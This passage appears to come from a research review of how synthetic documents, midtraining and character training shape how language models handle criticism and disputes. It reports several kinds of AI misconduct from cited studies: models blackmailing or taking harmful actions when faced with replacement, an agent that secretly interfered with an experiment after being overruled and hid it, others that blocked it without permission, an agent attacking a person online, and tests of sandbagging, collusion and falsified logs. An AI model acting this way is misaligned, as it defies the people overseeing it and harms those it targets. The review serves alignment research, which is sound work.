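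That is weaker support for giving reasons than it appears, because the sentence states a policy without explaining it. Adding a neutral sentence, which said that the question came from a larger set of problems, raised the figure to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Some of the benefit of adding reasons may therefore not depend on their content.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three versions of the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said the model should follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from American interests. The choice of version made little difference to honesty or misbehaviour. The third version's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on trust. That is a rather indirect reason not to hurt people,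 so the experiment is weak evidence about the kind of ethical reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues used.

In conflicts, explaining the reasons for a response might matter most when two good habits, such as apologizing and standing firm, call for different replies. A model trained only on examples of apologies and firm replies, without the reasons for them, has to infer when each is appropriate. If the examples explain that an apology was right because the criticism was correct, the model can apply that reason to a new argument.

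### The same fine-tuning with different documents

Model spec midtraining tests this idea more directly. A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained base models on synthetic documents discussing a spec, then fine-tuned them on conversations that showed the intended behaviour.

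In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. In one spec, they explained that the model has these preferences because it values affordable things, and in the other, because it values American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

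The two models generalized differently from those conversations. The first tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American opinions on politics and culture. The conversations were consistent with both tendencies, and the documents influenced which one each model learned. The effect may not be very reliable, since Baines and colleagues found it small and inconsistent when they repeated the experiment on six models.

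Conversations about conflict can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose every training example shows a user correctly pointing out a mistake and an assistant admitting it. The assistant might do this because it cares about the truth or because it wants to please the user. Both motives produce the same reply as long as the user is right. If a user insisted that the capital of France is Lyon, an assistant that cares about the truth would politely disagree, while one that wants to please the user would give in.

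A developer could midtrain two models on documents about the same apologies, with each model seeing only one of these two explanations, fine-tune both on the same conversations, and test how they respond to users who are wrong. This would show whether synthetic documents can teach a model when to stand firm.

Li and colleagues also applied their method to agentic scenarios in which an AI learns that its company may replace it. They wrote a spec explaining how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm. They generated 41 million tokens of documents about the spec. The fine-tuning data consisted of conversations, each with one question and one answer.

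| Harmful actions in the scenarios | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtrained on documents, then fine-tuned | 5% | 7% |

The documents and conversations worked much better together than either did alone. Adding the documents reduced the number of conversations needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of conversation. But on Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on enough conversations with written-out reasoning did just as well without the documents. A developer with plenty of good conversations might therefore gain little from documents.

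The calm attitude in this spec resembles the one in Anthropic's stories, and it seems useful in quarrels too, because an agent that doesn't treat rejection as a threat has less reason to attack the person who rejected it. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the calming ideas from the effect of the rest of the spec.

Li and colleagues did separate the effects of explanations and rules in another test, by adding either explanations of the underlying values or more detailed sub-rules to a set of five rules. Both additions improved behaviour, but explanations were better at stopping the model from twisting its own rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations.

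This matters in a quarrel because people often retaliate in the name of a principle. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, for example, presented its post as a stand against prejudice. A rule such as "stand up to bullying" is easy to misapply to an ordinary refusal, and explaining its purpose might make that less likely.

### What happens during reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three had also trained on documents about the constitution, followed by different sets of conversations. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better throughout, both in avoiding harm and in doing actively admirable things.

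This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues instead rewarded their models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through this training, the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b, but by the end the rates were about the same.

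The constitution also made the trained models more likely to justify their harmful answers. In 92% of the cases where they gave a harmful answer, they first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because an improvised blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of such cases after the same reinforcement learning. A model trained to value patience and then rewarded for hostility might likewise learn to argue that a particular user deserved it.

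De la Fuente and Conmy found that later fine-tuning on harmless data could erase the behaviour Li and colleagues had taught, though it lasted better in models that had trained on the documents first. Mixing in the model's own ordinary answers also helped, and restored most of the ability it had lost on a difficult science test. This gives developers a reason to mix conflict examples with ordinary material from the start instead of saving either for the end.

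### From blackmail to ordinary disputes

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. *AM-Bench* (2026), an outside test, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave compliant and fully reasoned responses 85.4% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 99.5% of the time. Anthropic changed many other parts of its training over the same period, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the stories or the advice.

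Kutasov and colleagues say they experimented mostly on small and medium-sized Claude models and don't fully understand why training on documents works so well. Other companies might get different results with their own models. The researchers also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if reinforcement learning rewards cheating, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

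*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for such situations, and one of its scenarios is close to a workplace dispute. An AI research agent objects to an experiment because it thinks the experiment could harm the welfare of the model involved. The project leader overrules the agent and, after it raises the issue again, restricts its posting rights. The agent can let the experiment run, refuse to help, or interfere.

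Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. None of the Claude models interfered secretly, but they often stopped or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Opus 4.7 did this in 2 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8, and Opus 4.6 in 13. Openly blocking a decision is much better than sabotage or blackmail, but the agent still hasn't accepted the refusal. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that made models fail, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these rates aren't typical.

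Anthropic's closest work on everyday disputes is on relationship advice. Anthropic found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks Claude is more sycophantic when users push back because it has learned to be helpful and empathetic, and hears only one side of the story.

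Anthropic then identified how users push back, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and used these patterns to build synthetic training scenarios. The scenarios are a good starting point for conflict data because they copy how people argue with an assistant. Claude's mistake in these conversations was giving in, so stories about kind AIs might not correct it.

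## Trait training of Gemini 3 Flash and the flaws of generated text

In June 2026, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind described using methods like Anthropic's to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits. In two of their four tests, a conversation partner pressed the model over several turns, which is closer to a quarrel than the blackmail scenario is. They also found that their generated training text often portrayed criticism badly.

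### A list of traits and two kinds of text

The researchers wrote a "traits document", a short list of qualities they wanted Gemini to have, and used it to generate midtraining documents and chat examples. The midtraining documents were written as Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers, and described a world in which Gemini already has these traits. In each chat example, an assistant displayed a trait while answering a single message, usually a request for difficult advice.

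The process for making the chat examples closely followed Anthropic's. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote and revised both sides of each chat. The researchers also added a useful check of how a model would answer each message without special instructions. If the answer was full of platitudes, they could have the message changed so that a good answer had to deal with the details. Conflict data would benefit from the same check, because a model learns little from a complaint it already answers well.

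### Four tests unlike the training

| Test | What the model faces |
|---|---|
| Delusions | It acts as a therapist, while another model plays a client with increasingly delusional beliefs |
| Performance pressure | It uses tools to reach a target, and could do so by breaking a rule |
| Agentic misalignment | It can send emails, and faces a threat to its goals or autonomy |
| Trait audit | Another model spends five turns trying to make it violate one of its traits |

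Chat training improved results on all four tests, by amounts the researchers describe as mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of them and often added to the benefit of chat training. The model's general ability stayed about the same.

The trait audit is the closest of the four to a conflict. Before each message, the auditing model chooses whether to push harder, ease off or try something else. The audit can therefore expose a model that changes its position whenever a user pushes back, which no single-message test can detect. But it covers every trait in the document, so a better overall score doesn't show how much better the model became at holding its position. The delusion test measures whether the model gives in, but a model that coldly dismissed the client could still do well on it.

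Chat training succeeded, but SFT had failed to calm Gemma. Soligo and colleagues trained a finished assistant on a few hundred calm replies, whereas the Google DeepMind researchers reviewed and rewrote their examples and mixed them into the model's main SFT data. They also tried DPO, which had worked on Gemma. Ordinary DPO made the rejected replies extremely unlikely without making the good ones more likely. A modified version sometimes did slightly better than SFT but was harder to train reliably. DPO may therefore not be better than SFT in general.

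### Reciting traits before showing them

To test whether models knew the traits, the researchers asked open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well each point in the answers matched the document. Midtraining improved these scores much more than chat training did. But the first midtrained models could recite the traits without reliably showing them in conversation, the problem Kutasov and colleagues had warned about.

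The researchers also spent weeks on versions of midtraining that didn't work, many of which badly damaged the model's abilities. They think it helped to start from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, and to plan which trait each document would show, how Gemini would show it, and how readers would learn the reason. They didn't test most of these changes separately, so this is practical advice more than an experimental finding.

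### When the critic is always wrong

Many of the early midtraining documents had the same plot, in which a character criticises something Gemini did, then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The researchers call this a "conversion arc" and think it sent the model a muddled signal. They call another common flaw "propaganda", meaning corporate-sounding praise of the model with little to back it up.

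A model learns what criticism usually means from the whole set of stories, so hundreds of them can teach a bad lesson even if Gemini behaves well in each one. If the critic is always wrong, the model learns to treat a complaint as a sign that the user has misunderstood. It gets no examples of an AI finding that a complaint is right and correcting the mistake. Given the bug report about the file that never closes, it might explain why the code is fine instead of fixing it.

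An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that nine in ten critics in the stories are wrong, and the model starts with the same estimate for real users. A user then complains and pastes in an error message that is four times as likely to appear if the complaint is justified. The odds that the user is right rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%, so the model would probably defend its work. If critics in the stories had been right half the time, the same error message would have raised the probability to 80%, and the model would probably have fixed its work instead.

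The stories in which a critic is won over also always end with the AI proved right. Real critics often leave unconvinced, like the Wikipedia editors whose disputes simply stopped. A model trained on these stories would have no example of an AI that holds a correct position, fails to persuade anyone and ends the conversation civilly.

Making the critic always right would cause the opposite problem. The Google DeepMind researchers point out that if every example shows a trait in a situation that calls for it, a model may learn to show the trait all the time. This happened when they tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification of everything, even "What is 1+1?"

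The researchers suspect that a traits document works better if it also explains when a trait doesn't apply and how to weigh it against others. A collection of conflict stories would similarly need critics who are right, wrong and partly right, and some who never change their minds. It would also need ordinary conversations, so that the model doesn't treat every question as an attack.

Mixing in ordinary SFT data helped prevent other side effects. None of the synthetic chats used tools, so some models became worse at using them. In the performance-pressure test, a model that can no longer use a tool can appear to refuse on principle. Similarly, in a conflict test, a model that has lost track of an argument could appear to concede graciously.

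### Counting patterns across the whole dataset

Because nobody can spot these problems by checking examples one at a time, the researchers built a procedure for finding them:

1. Scan: a language model reads batches of examples together and lists recurring features of their structure, style and behaviour.
2. Cluster: the procedure merges similar features and keeps those that appeared in more than one scan.
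3. Count: a model checks a larger sample for each remaining feature, using both a loose and a strict definition.

The researchers used this procedure to investigate why one model was doing worse on the delusion test. They found that too many of the training replies opened by validating the user's feelings, which they suspected could lead a model to accept whatever the user believed. Another common pattern was to open by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user's premise. Each pattern appeared in more than 20% of the data.

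They then removed the examples with one pattern or the other and retrained the model. Validating openings fell from 26% to 20% of replies, and direct verdicts from 52% to 41%. Neither change affected the delusion scores much, and they remained much better than those of a model trained without the synthetic chats.

This is some evidence that acknowledging a user's feelings doesn't make a model accept the user's beliefs. It fits Isley and colleagues' finding that a reply can address someone's perspective without changing its verdict. But the test was weak, because a fifth of the replies still opened by validating feelings.

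A developer could use the same procedure on conflict stories before training, to count how often the critic is right, how often the AI apologises and how often the critic changes their mind. That would take much less work than discovering a bad habit in the finished model.

### Generated and human bullying

Generated conflicts also differ from human ones in ways that can be counted. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compares human and generated group chats about bullying. In the ten human chats, which total 2,192 messages, teenagers played a victim, bullies and supporters of each side. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok-2 each generated 40 chats from the same scenarios. In one scenario, a shy boy invites classmates to his ballet performance.

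A classifier labelled messages in which the writer apologised or defended someone, and "repair" covers both labels. Three judges also rated short extracts without knowing which ones humans had written.

| Source of the chats | Messages from the victim's friends that apologise or defend | Plausibility of the roles (out of 5) | Social realism (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 25% | 4.5 | 4.4 |
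| GPT-4o | 71% | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Grok-2 | 99% | 4.7 | 4.0 |

In Grok's chats, the victim's friends did almost nothing but defend or apologise. In the human chats, about 20% of the friends' messages gave orders or made accusations, compared with 9% of the bullies' messages. Jokes made up 5% of the human friends' messages, while the generated friends almost never joked.

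The judges nevertheless found the roles in Grok's chats slightly more plausible than those in the human chats. A developer who read a few extracts could easily approve a dataset in which every friend behaves the same way.

The repair measure can't show that models apologise too much, because it counts "I didn't do it" and "leave him alone" along with "I'm sorry". The teenagers were also acting, and ten chats are a small sample. Neither the human chats nor Grok's contain many examples of a bully making amends, since repair made up 1.4% of the bullies' messages in the human chats and none in Grok's.

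The timing of the hostility differed too. In the human chats, toxicity rose and fell, peaked again around the middle and declined towards the end. In Grok's chats, it tended to move the opposite way. GPT-4o followed the human pattern more closely, but its chats were so mild that the judges recognised bullying in only two-thirds of the extracts.

### An argument over a basketball jersey

The best comparison of human and generated disputes uses *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of disputes in which people act out a quarrel between an online seller and a customer who bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong jersey, the seller believes the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a nasty review of the other. Participants can negotiate over a refund, the reviews and apologies, and they earn a bonus for getting what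 they said they wanted most.

The collection includes 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries. GPT-4 took the other role for the 749 people who had no human partner within seven minutes. The published analysis covers only disputes between two humans, so it doesn't show whether people argued differently with GPT-4.

About 18% of the human disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% of the deal-making conversations in a similar collection. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers. In the disputes that failed, sellers answered with anger and buyers became angrier. In those that ended in agreement, sellers tended not to return the anger, and buyers calmed down. This is only a correlation, but the successful disputes could be a good source of examples of people replying calmly to anger.

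In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models act out the same quarrel. They gave the models personalities that matched the range among the human participants, and compared 250 disputes from each model with 248 human ones.

| Participants | Disputes in which someone walked away | Average anger (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 13% | 0.29 |
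| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 0.50 |

Claude's characters were the angriest but never walked away. In one of its disputes, both sides trade accusations about lying and damaged reputations, then settle when the seller agrees to apologise. A model trained on many such disputes might learn that furious arguments always end in a deal, while one trained on Gemini's might learn that about half end without one. Anger also varied less among the models than among people.

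A follow-up, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), looked at the order in which the parties did things. People usually began by discussing the facts and moved on to their needs, proposals and concessions. The models mostly began with proposals, and made concessions earlier and more often than people did. Claude was the only model that discussed the facts much at the start.

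This matters because a party can't address the substance of a complaint without finding out what happened. If the listing promised a particular jersey, the seller owes a refund, and if it didn't, the buyer should withdraw the review. A dispute that goes straight to compromise may look constructive even though nobody has checked who is right. A model that learned from such disputes might offer a compromise when it should admit a mistake or politely refuse.

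Other research suggests that generated conversations are too pleasant. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared chatroom conversations generated by eight models with human ones. The generated conversations were more positive and more repetitive, and those on debate topics were the most repetitive. The researchers partly blame preference data, which tends to favour cheerful responses. But the human conversations were friendly small talk, so they are a poor standard for judging debates.

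These results are compatible with the angry jersey disputes, since models may avoid friction when nobody asks for it and exaggerate it when told to act out a quarrel. Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Newer ones may write more realistic conflicts, but a developer would still need to check.

### Models as mediators

Models seem to do better when helping other people settle a dispute. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, recruited 164 people to play the seller in the jersey quarrel, with GPT-4o as the buyer. Some sellers had no mediator, some had an inexperienced human, and some had a system that used GPT-5 mini to time its interventions and GPT-5 to write them. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did. It also suggested more trade-offs, but the evidence that these led to better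 deals for both sides was marginal.

A mediator has an easier task than an assistant under attack, because nobody is rejecting the mediator's work. The experiment shows that models can write calming messages, but not that they would stay calm when attacked. It also compared the models with novices. *ProMediConv*, a test built from 972 Chinese legal mediation cases, found that current models still have limitations in complex disputes.

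In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts compared human and simulated mediations of 20 disputes and often had no preference. One of the larger differences was in whether the parties avoided being offensive, where the experts preferred the simulation in six disputes and the human version in one. A model can't learn how to answer an offensive person from text in which nobody is offensive.

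*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) scores long disputes by judging each topic only on the messages that advance it. These scores agreed with experts more than twice as well as scores from judging every message on every topic. A conflict test could use this approach to check whether a model had dealt with each part of a complaint.

### A public recipe for training character

Character training aims to give an assistant particular traits and values. Most researchers can't train Gemini or Claude, but they can repeat a published method on a small open model. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the code, data and trained models for *Open Character Training*. They used versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and trained each to have 11 different characters.

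The training has three stages:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".
2. A larger model answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the small model answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the small model to favour the larger model's answers.
3. The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. It then trains on these by SFT.

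The last stage made the characters more stable. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the user then said, "Tell me more." A classifier tried to identify the intended character from the trained model's next reply. For Llama, the classifier scored 0.79 out of 1 after the first two stages and 0.95 after all three. In another test, the models usually stayed in character when told to stop role-playing. But neither test involved a user who criticised or rejected an answer.

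Several of the characters would be useful in a study of conflict. The "remorseful" one apologises too much, the "sycophantic" one always agrees, and the "flourishing" one tells people hard truths. Researchers could use the eight-turn rejection test to compare them with a new character whose constitution describes handling conflict well. Gemma would be a particularly interesting model to use. Before any of this training, Maiya and colleagues let the models choose which traits to adopt, and "anxious" ranked highest for Gemma in one version of the test.

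In the third stage, however, both sides of each generated conversation have the same character, so two patient, reasonable speakers may never find anything to argue about. One side should have a different character, and should sometimes be right.

### Whether synthetic stories could backfire

Some people worry that this kind of training could make a capable model distrust its developers. The model might recognise that a language model wrote the stories, since nothing else in its training text refers to them. It might then conclude that its developers tried to deceive it about the world, and take on the familiar role of a character who discovers that its world is fake and rebels. If it learned that role early, later training might not remove it.

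The objection assumes that models treat text differently if it looks fabricated. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Believe It or Not*. For each false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting it. The model often applied these claims in related tasks and defended them in arguments.

Training instilled the claims about equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. Another experiment started with poor documents that had obvious signs of being generated, such as unfilled name placeholders. Making them more realistic helped much less than making them consistent and direct.

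But claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were less robust, and the model's internal activity differed between these claims and things it had learned normally. More capable models might distinguish a wider range of text in this way. The experiments also used only about 20 million synthetic tokens per claim, far fewer than the 5.5 billion that Tice and colleagues used for alignment pretraining. They measured whether a model accepted a claim, not how it regarded the people who had trained it.

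To resent being trained on synthetic stories about good conduct, a model would also have to understand its situation while it was still learning from them, or remember them well enough to reconsider them later. Developers use synthetic text for many other purposes, such as teaching mathematics and programming, so it isn't obvious why a model would object to these stories in particular. Nobody seems to have looked very carefully for a model that resents its training for this reason, or to have found one.

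The simplest response is to tell the model that the stories are synthetic and explain what they are for. Slocum and colleagues found that telling a trained model it had just learned something false only slightly reduced its belief in the false claim, so being honest with the model might not lose much of the benefit. Stories about conflict are especially well suited to this because they can be openly fictional.

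An open label could still weaken the lesson if the model learned that people behave this way only in labelled stories. Researchers could check by training one model on labelled stories and another on the same stories without labels. They would test how both models respond to repeated rejection, and ask both to evaluate the developers who wrote the stories.

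## Two tests in which the effect of synthetic documents faded

Most of the experiments so far found that synthetic documents improved a model's behaviour, but two studies from 2026 found limits to that improvement. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March, found that the improvement shrank as the tests became less like the documents. In September, Baines and colleagues found that a small number of later training examples could almost cancel it. No user criticised or rejected the model's work in either study, so both bear on conflict only indirectly. But the effect of documents about conflict would have to survive the same kinds of later training.

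### Three versions of one model

OpenAI made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model it released in 2025. One version trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs behaving well (about 340 million tokens), another trained on the same number of documents about AIs behaving badly, and the third trained on neither set.

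In one of the good documents, an AI monitor called Astra reviews code written by another AI and chooses to be honest. In one of the bad ones, a monitor spots a security flaw in another AI's code and doesn't report it.

All three versions then received the same reasoning training, SFT followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. Afterwards the three versions scored about equally well on science and programming tests, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in their conduct.

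### From multiple choice to using tools

On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, which were the tests closest to the documents, the version trained on good documents did best, as expected, followed by the version with no documents and then the version trained on bad documents. The gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and all three versions scored much higher. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, for which nobody had written documents. One likely reason is that these models were more capable and reasoned before answering.

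In the next seven tests, the model wrote a reply. One tested whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for its models. Another used real ChatGPT conversations, chosen because they tend to bring out deception. In a third, the model could make a system more efficient by removing its safety checks. On five of the seven, the version trained on good documents and the version trained on bad ones scored about the same. The good version did better on a blackmail scenario, and the bad version did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult cases.

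The most distant tests gave the model longer tasks. Some tested for secret rule-breaking or deliberate underperformance. Others used programming problems that the model could pass only by cheating. The good version did best on tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on one about checking long documents. Averaged over these tests, the three versions did not differ significantly.

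The weight that a synthetic case carries in a real situation, called λ earlier, therefore depends on the situation as well as the documents. The same 340 million tokens had an effect on questions that resembled them but hardly any when the model was completing a task. Similarly, documents about AIs taking criticism well might improve a model's answer to "How should an assistant respond to a rude user?" but do little for its eighth reply to a user who keeps rejecting its work.

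### Why documents about bad AIs sometimes helped

On the chat tests, both versions trained on documents did at least as well as the version trained on none, and clearly better on the blackmail and well-being tests. Training on documents about AIs that betray their developers apparently did no harm there and may have helped, which is hard to explain if a model simply copies the AIs described in its training documents.

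OpenAI suggests that the subject of the documents mattered more than the example they set. Both kinds of document describe how an AI might misbehave and why it might be tempted to. A model that has read a lot about this may notice it sooner in a new situation and may also learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during that training, even though it only rewarded correct answers to technical problems. This resembles the earlier finding that some text from 4chan made a model's toxicity easier to reduce.

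The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the third version had no extra documents of any kind. The improvement might have come from training on 340 million more tokens, whatever they were about. A fourth version, trained on as many documents about another subject, would help settle the question. OpenAI also says the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, which would raise their scores without improving their behaviour elsewhere.

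If salience does explain the result, documents about conflict could safely include some characters who behave badly. A story in which an AI snaps at a reviewer might still teach a model to notice when it is about to do the same. But the stories in *Story Imprinting* taught GPT-4.1 to retaliate against rude users, so relying on this would be risky. One difference is that those stories came at the very end of GPT-4.1's training, whereas OpenAI's model went through a lot of further training after its documents.

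### A dispatcher with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues tested whether documents can determine a model's motive when its later training leaves the motive open. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign trading voyages to ships' crews. A dispatcher could follow a charter or choose the cheapest crew.

Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage needs. The qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year gets the job, and three more rules break ties. Cost does not appear anywhere in the charter.

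In one example, five crews bid for a voyage with a difficulty of 4. Only Kest has a skill rating of 4 or more, so Kest is the right choice under the charter. Kest is also the cheapest at 405 coins, followed by Uvara at 510. Because "Kest" is the right answer under both rules, it can't be used to infer the dispatcher's motive. If Uvara had charged 100 coins instead of 235 to prepare for the voyage, its total would have been 375, and the two rules would have led to different choices.

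The largest model in the study was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. One version trained on manuals, memos, incident reports and other documents about dispatchers who aim to follow the charter exactly. These documents came to 47.5 million tokens, repeated four times for a total of 190 million, and were mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Another version trained on documents about dispatchers who minimise cost, and a control trained only on ordinary text.

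Each version then had some general training as an assistant, followed by fine-tuning on 8,192 example assignments. In every example, as in Kest's case, both rules gave the same answer. The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the rules disagreed.

### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

When nothing contradicted the charter documents, the version trained on them followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for the control. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the rules conflicted and the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew.

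| Midtraining of GLM-4.5-Air | Followed the charter after ambiguous examples | After 2% of examples favoured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 190 million tokens of charter documents | 90% | 13% |
| 1 billion tokens of charter documents | 89% | 17% |
| Ordinary text only | 37% | 5% |

Using five times as many charter documents made little difference. The documents still had a small effect in this model (13%, compared with 5% for the control), but they had no advantage over the control in a 27-billion-parameter model.

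Replacing 2% of the examples could have this effect because only those 164 replacements gave the model a reason to prefer one rule over the other. The remaining 8,028 examples fit both. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that dispatchers follow the charter, and each cost-favouring example is ten times as likely if they minimise cost instead. Three such examples would reduce its confidence to about 9%, however many ambiguous ones it also saw. Training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but it shows why the share of the whole dataset can be misleading.

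Whether the model did anything wrong is also debatable. A new employee who saw the cheapest crew win 164 times, contrary to the charter, would reasonably conclude that the company cared about cost. The result is most worrying when the examples are mistakes the developer failed to notice.

Conflict data could easily contain such mistakes. Most of the conversations might show an assistant correcting a real error after a user points it out, while a few show it abandoning a correct answer because the user insisted. Those few would be the only examples of what to do when the user is wrong, so a developer should check them much more carefully than the rest.

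The effect faded less in the reverse test. The version trained on cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. After training on 164 examples that favoured the charter, it did so 46% of the time, still slightly more often than it followed the charter. The control had also leaned towards cost, so the charter may have been the harder motive to teach.

The researchers also varied how much more the charter's choice cost than the cheapest crew. After purely ambiguous examples, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter about as often when the extra cost was high as when it was low. After the 2% replacement, it followed the charter less often as the extra cost rose. An assistant with similarly mixed training might stand by a correct answer after one mild objection but abandon it after several angry ones.

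### Endorsing the charter without following it

The 90% and 13% models behaved very differently as dispatchers but were nearly indistinguishable in conversation. Baines and colleagues quizzed both on the charter, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed everyday questions in which rules conflicted with profit. In one, a fairness policy entitles a supplier to the next order, but another supplier is cheaper. The two models knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally often.

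Asking a model how it handles criticism could therefore miss a serious problem. It might say that it considers each objection on its merits, then apologise for a correct answer as soon as someone objects. Similarly, the first midtrained versions of Gemini could recite their traits but didn't reliably show them.

Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link between knowledge and behaviour. Their experimental models that remembered the constitution best also tended to give the best answers to open questions and to blackmail least. But none of those models was later trained on examples that contradicted the constitution. Training on more documents could improve both a model's memory and its conduct, while later training changed only its conduct. A quiz can therefore show that a model has learned from the documents, but not that it still acts on them.

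Naming the charter in the prompt and telling a 27-billion-parameter model to follow it didn't make the model do so more often either. Only including the full rules in the prompt made a clear difference. A developer who wants an assistant to take criticism well might likewise get better results by spelling out what that involves than by reminding it of its values.

### Rules that the examples left out

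Developers can't demonstrate every situation an assistant will face, and documents are supposed to help with the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this with documents that covered all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew, and examples that followed the charter but never depended on two of those rules.

The models and the controls both followed the five practised rules almost perfectly, so the examples alone were enough to teach those. On the two unpractised rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success from 19% to 53% and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. Despite these gains, neither model followed the unpractised rules reliably.

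Much of the benefit came from documents that worked through a case. One memo compares four crews that are tied on the first two criteria and shows why the one that deferred the most voyages that quarter gets the job. Other documents explain the same rule without working through a case. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two unpractised rules with more of these explanations, the gains shrank in both models.

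They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on the documents with every worked case removed, then fine-tuned it on ambiguous examples. It followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% when the documents included worked cases and 22% for the control. About two-thirds of the documents' effect therefore depended on the cases.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that Claude learned more from good behaviour accompanied by reasons than from good behaviour alone, because both sets of charter documents explained what the dispatcher was trying to achieve. Across the two studies, documents that gave only reasons or only cases did poorly. An article explaining that good assistants welcome feedback is therefore unlikely to be enough. A document about conflict should probably include the criticism, the reply and the reason for the reply.

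A second experiment used an invented programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons. The documents described eight unusual rules, but the later examples used only four of them. Before those examples, GLM-4.5-Air used the other four rules in about 75% of the problems designed for them. After 1,024 examples, it used them in only 50%. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 48% to 9%.

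None of the examples contradicted the unpractised rules, so leaving a behaviour out of later training may be enough to weaken it. An assistant whose later training contains only pleasant conversations could lose some of what it learned from documents about difficult ones.

The Python experiment also shows how a test can mislead. The models solved more and more of the problems whose reference solutions used the unpractised rules, but their own solutions nearly always avoided those rules. A conflict test that checks only whether a conversation ended calmly could have the same flaw.

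### Reinforcement learning instead of examples

The effect of the documents also depended on the method of later training. Baines and colleagues trained a base model from Google's Gemma 4 family on the charter documents and transferred the resulting changes to the finished assistant. They then used either SFT or reinforcement learning to teach it to assign crews, in both cases on voyages where the two rules agreed.

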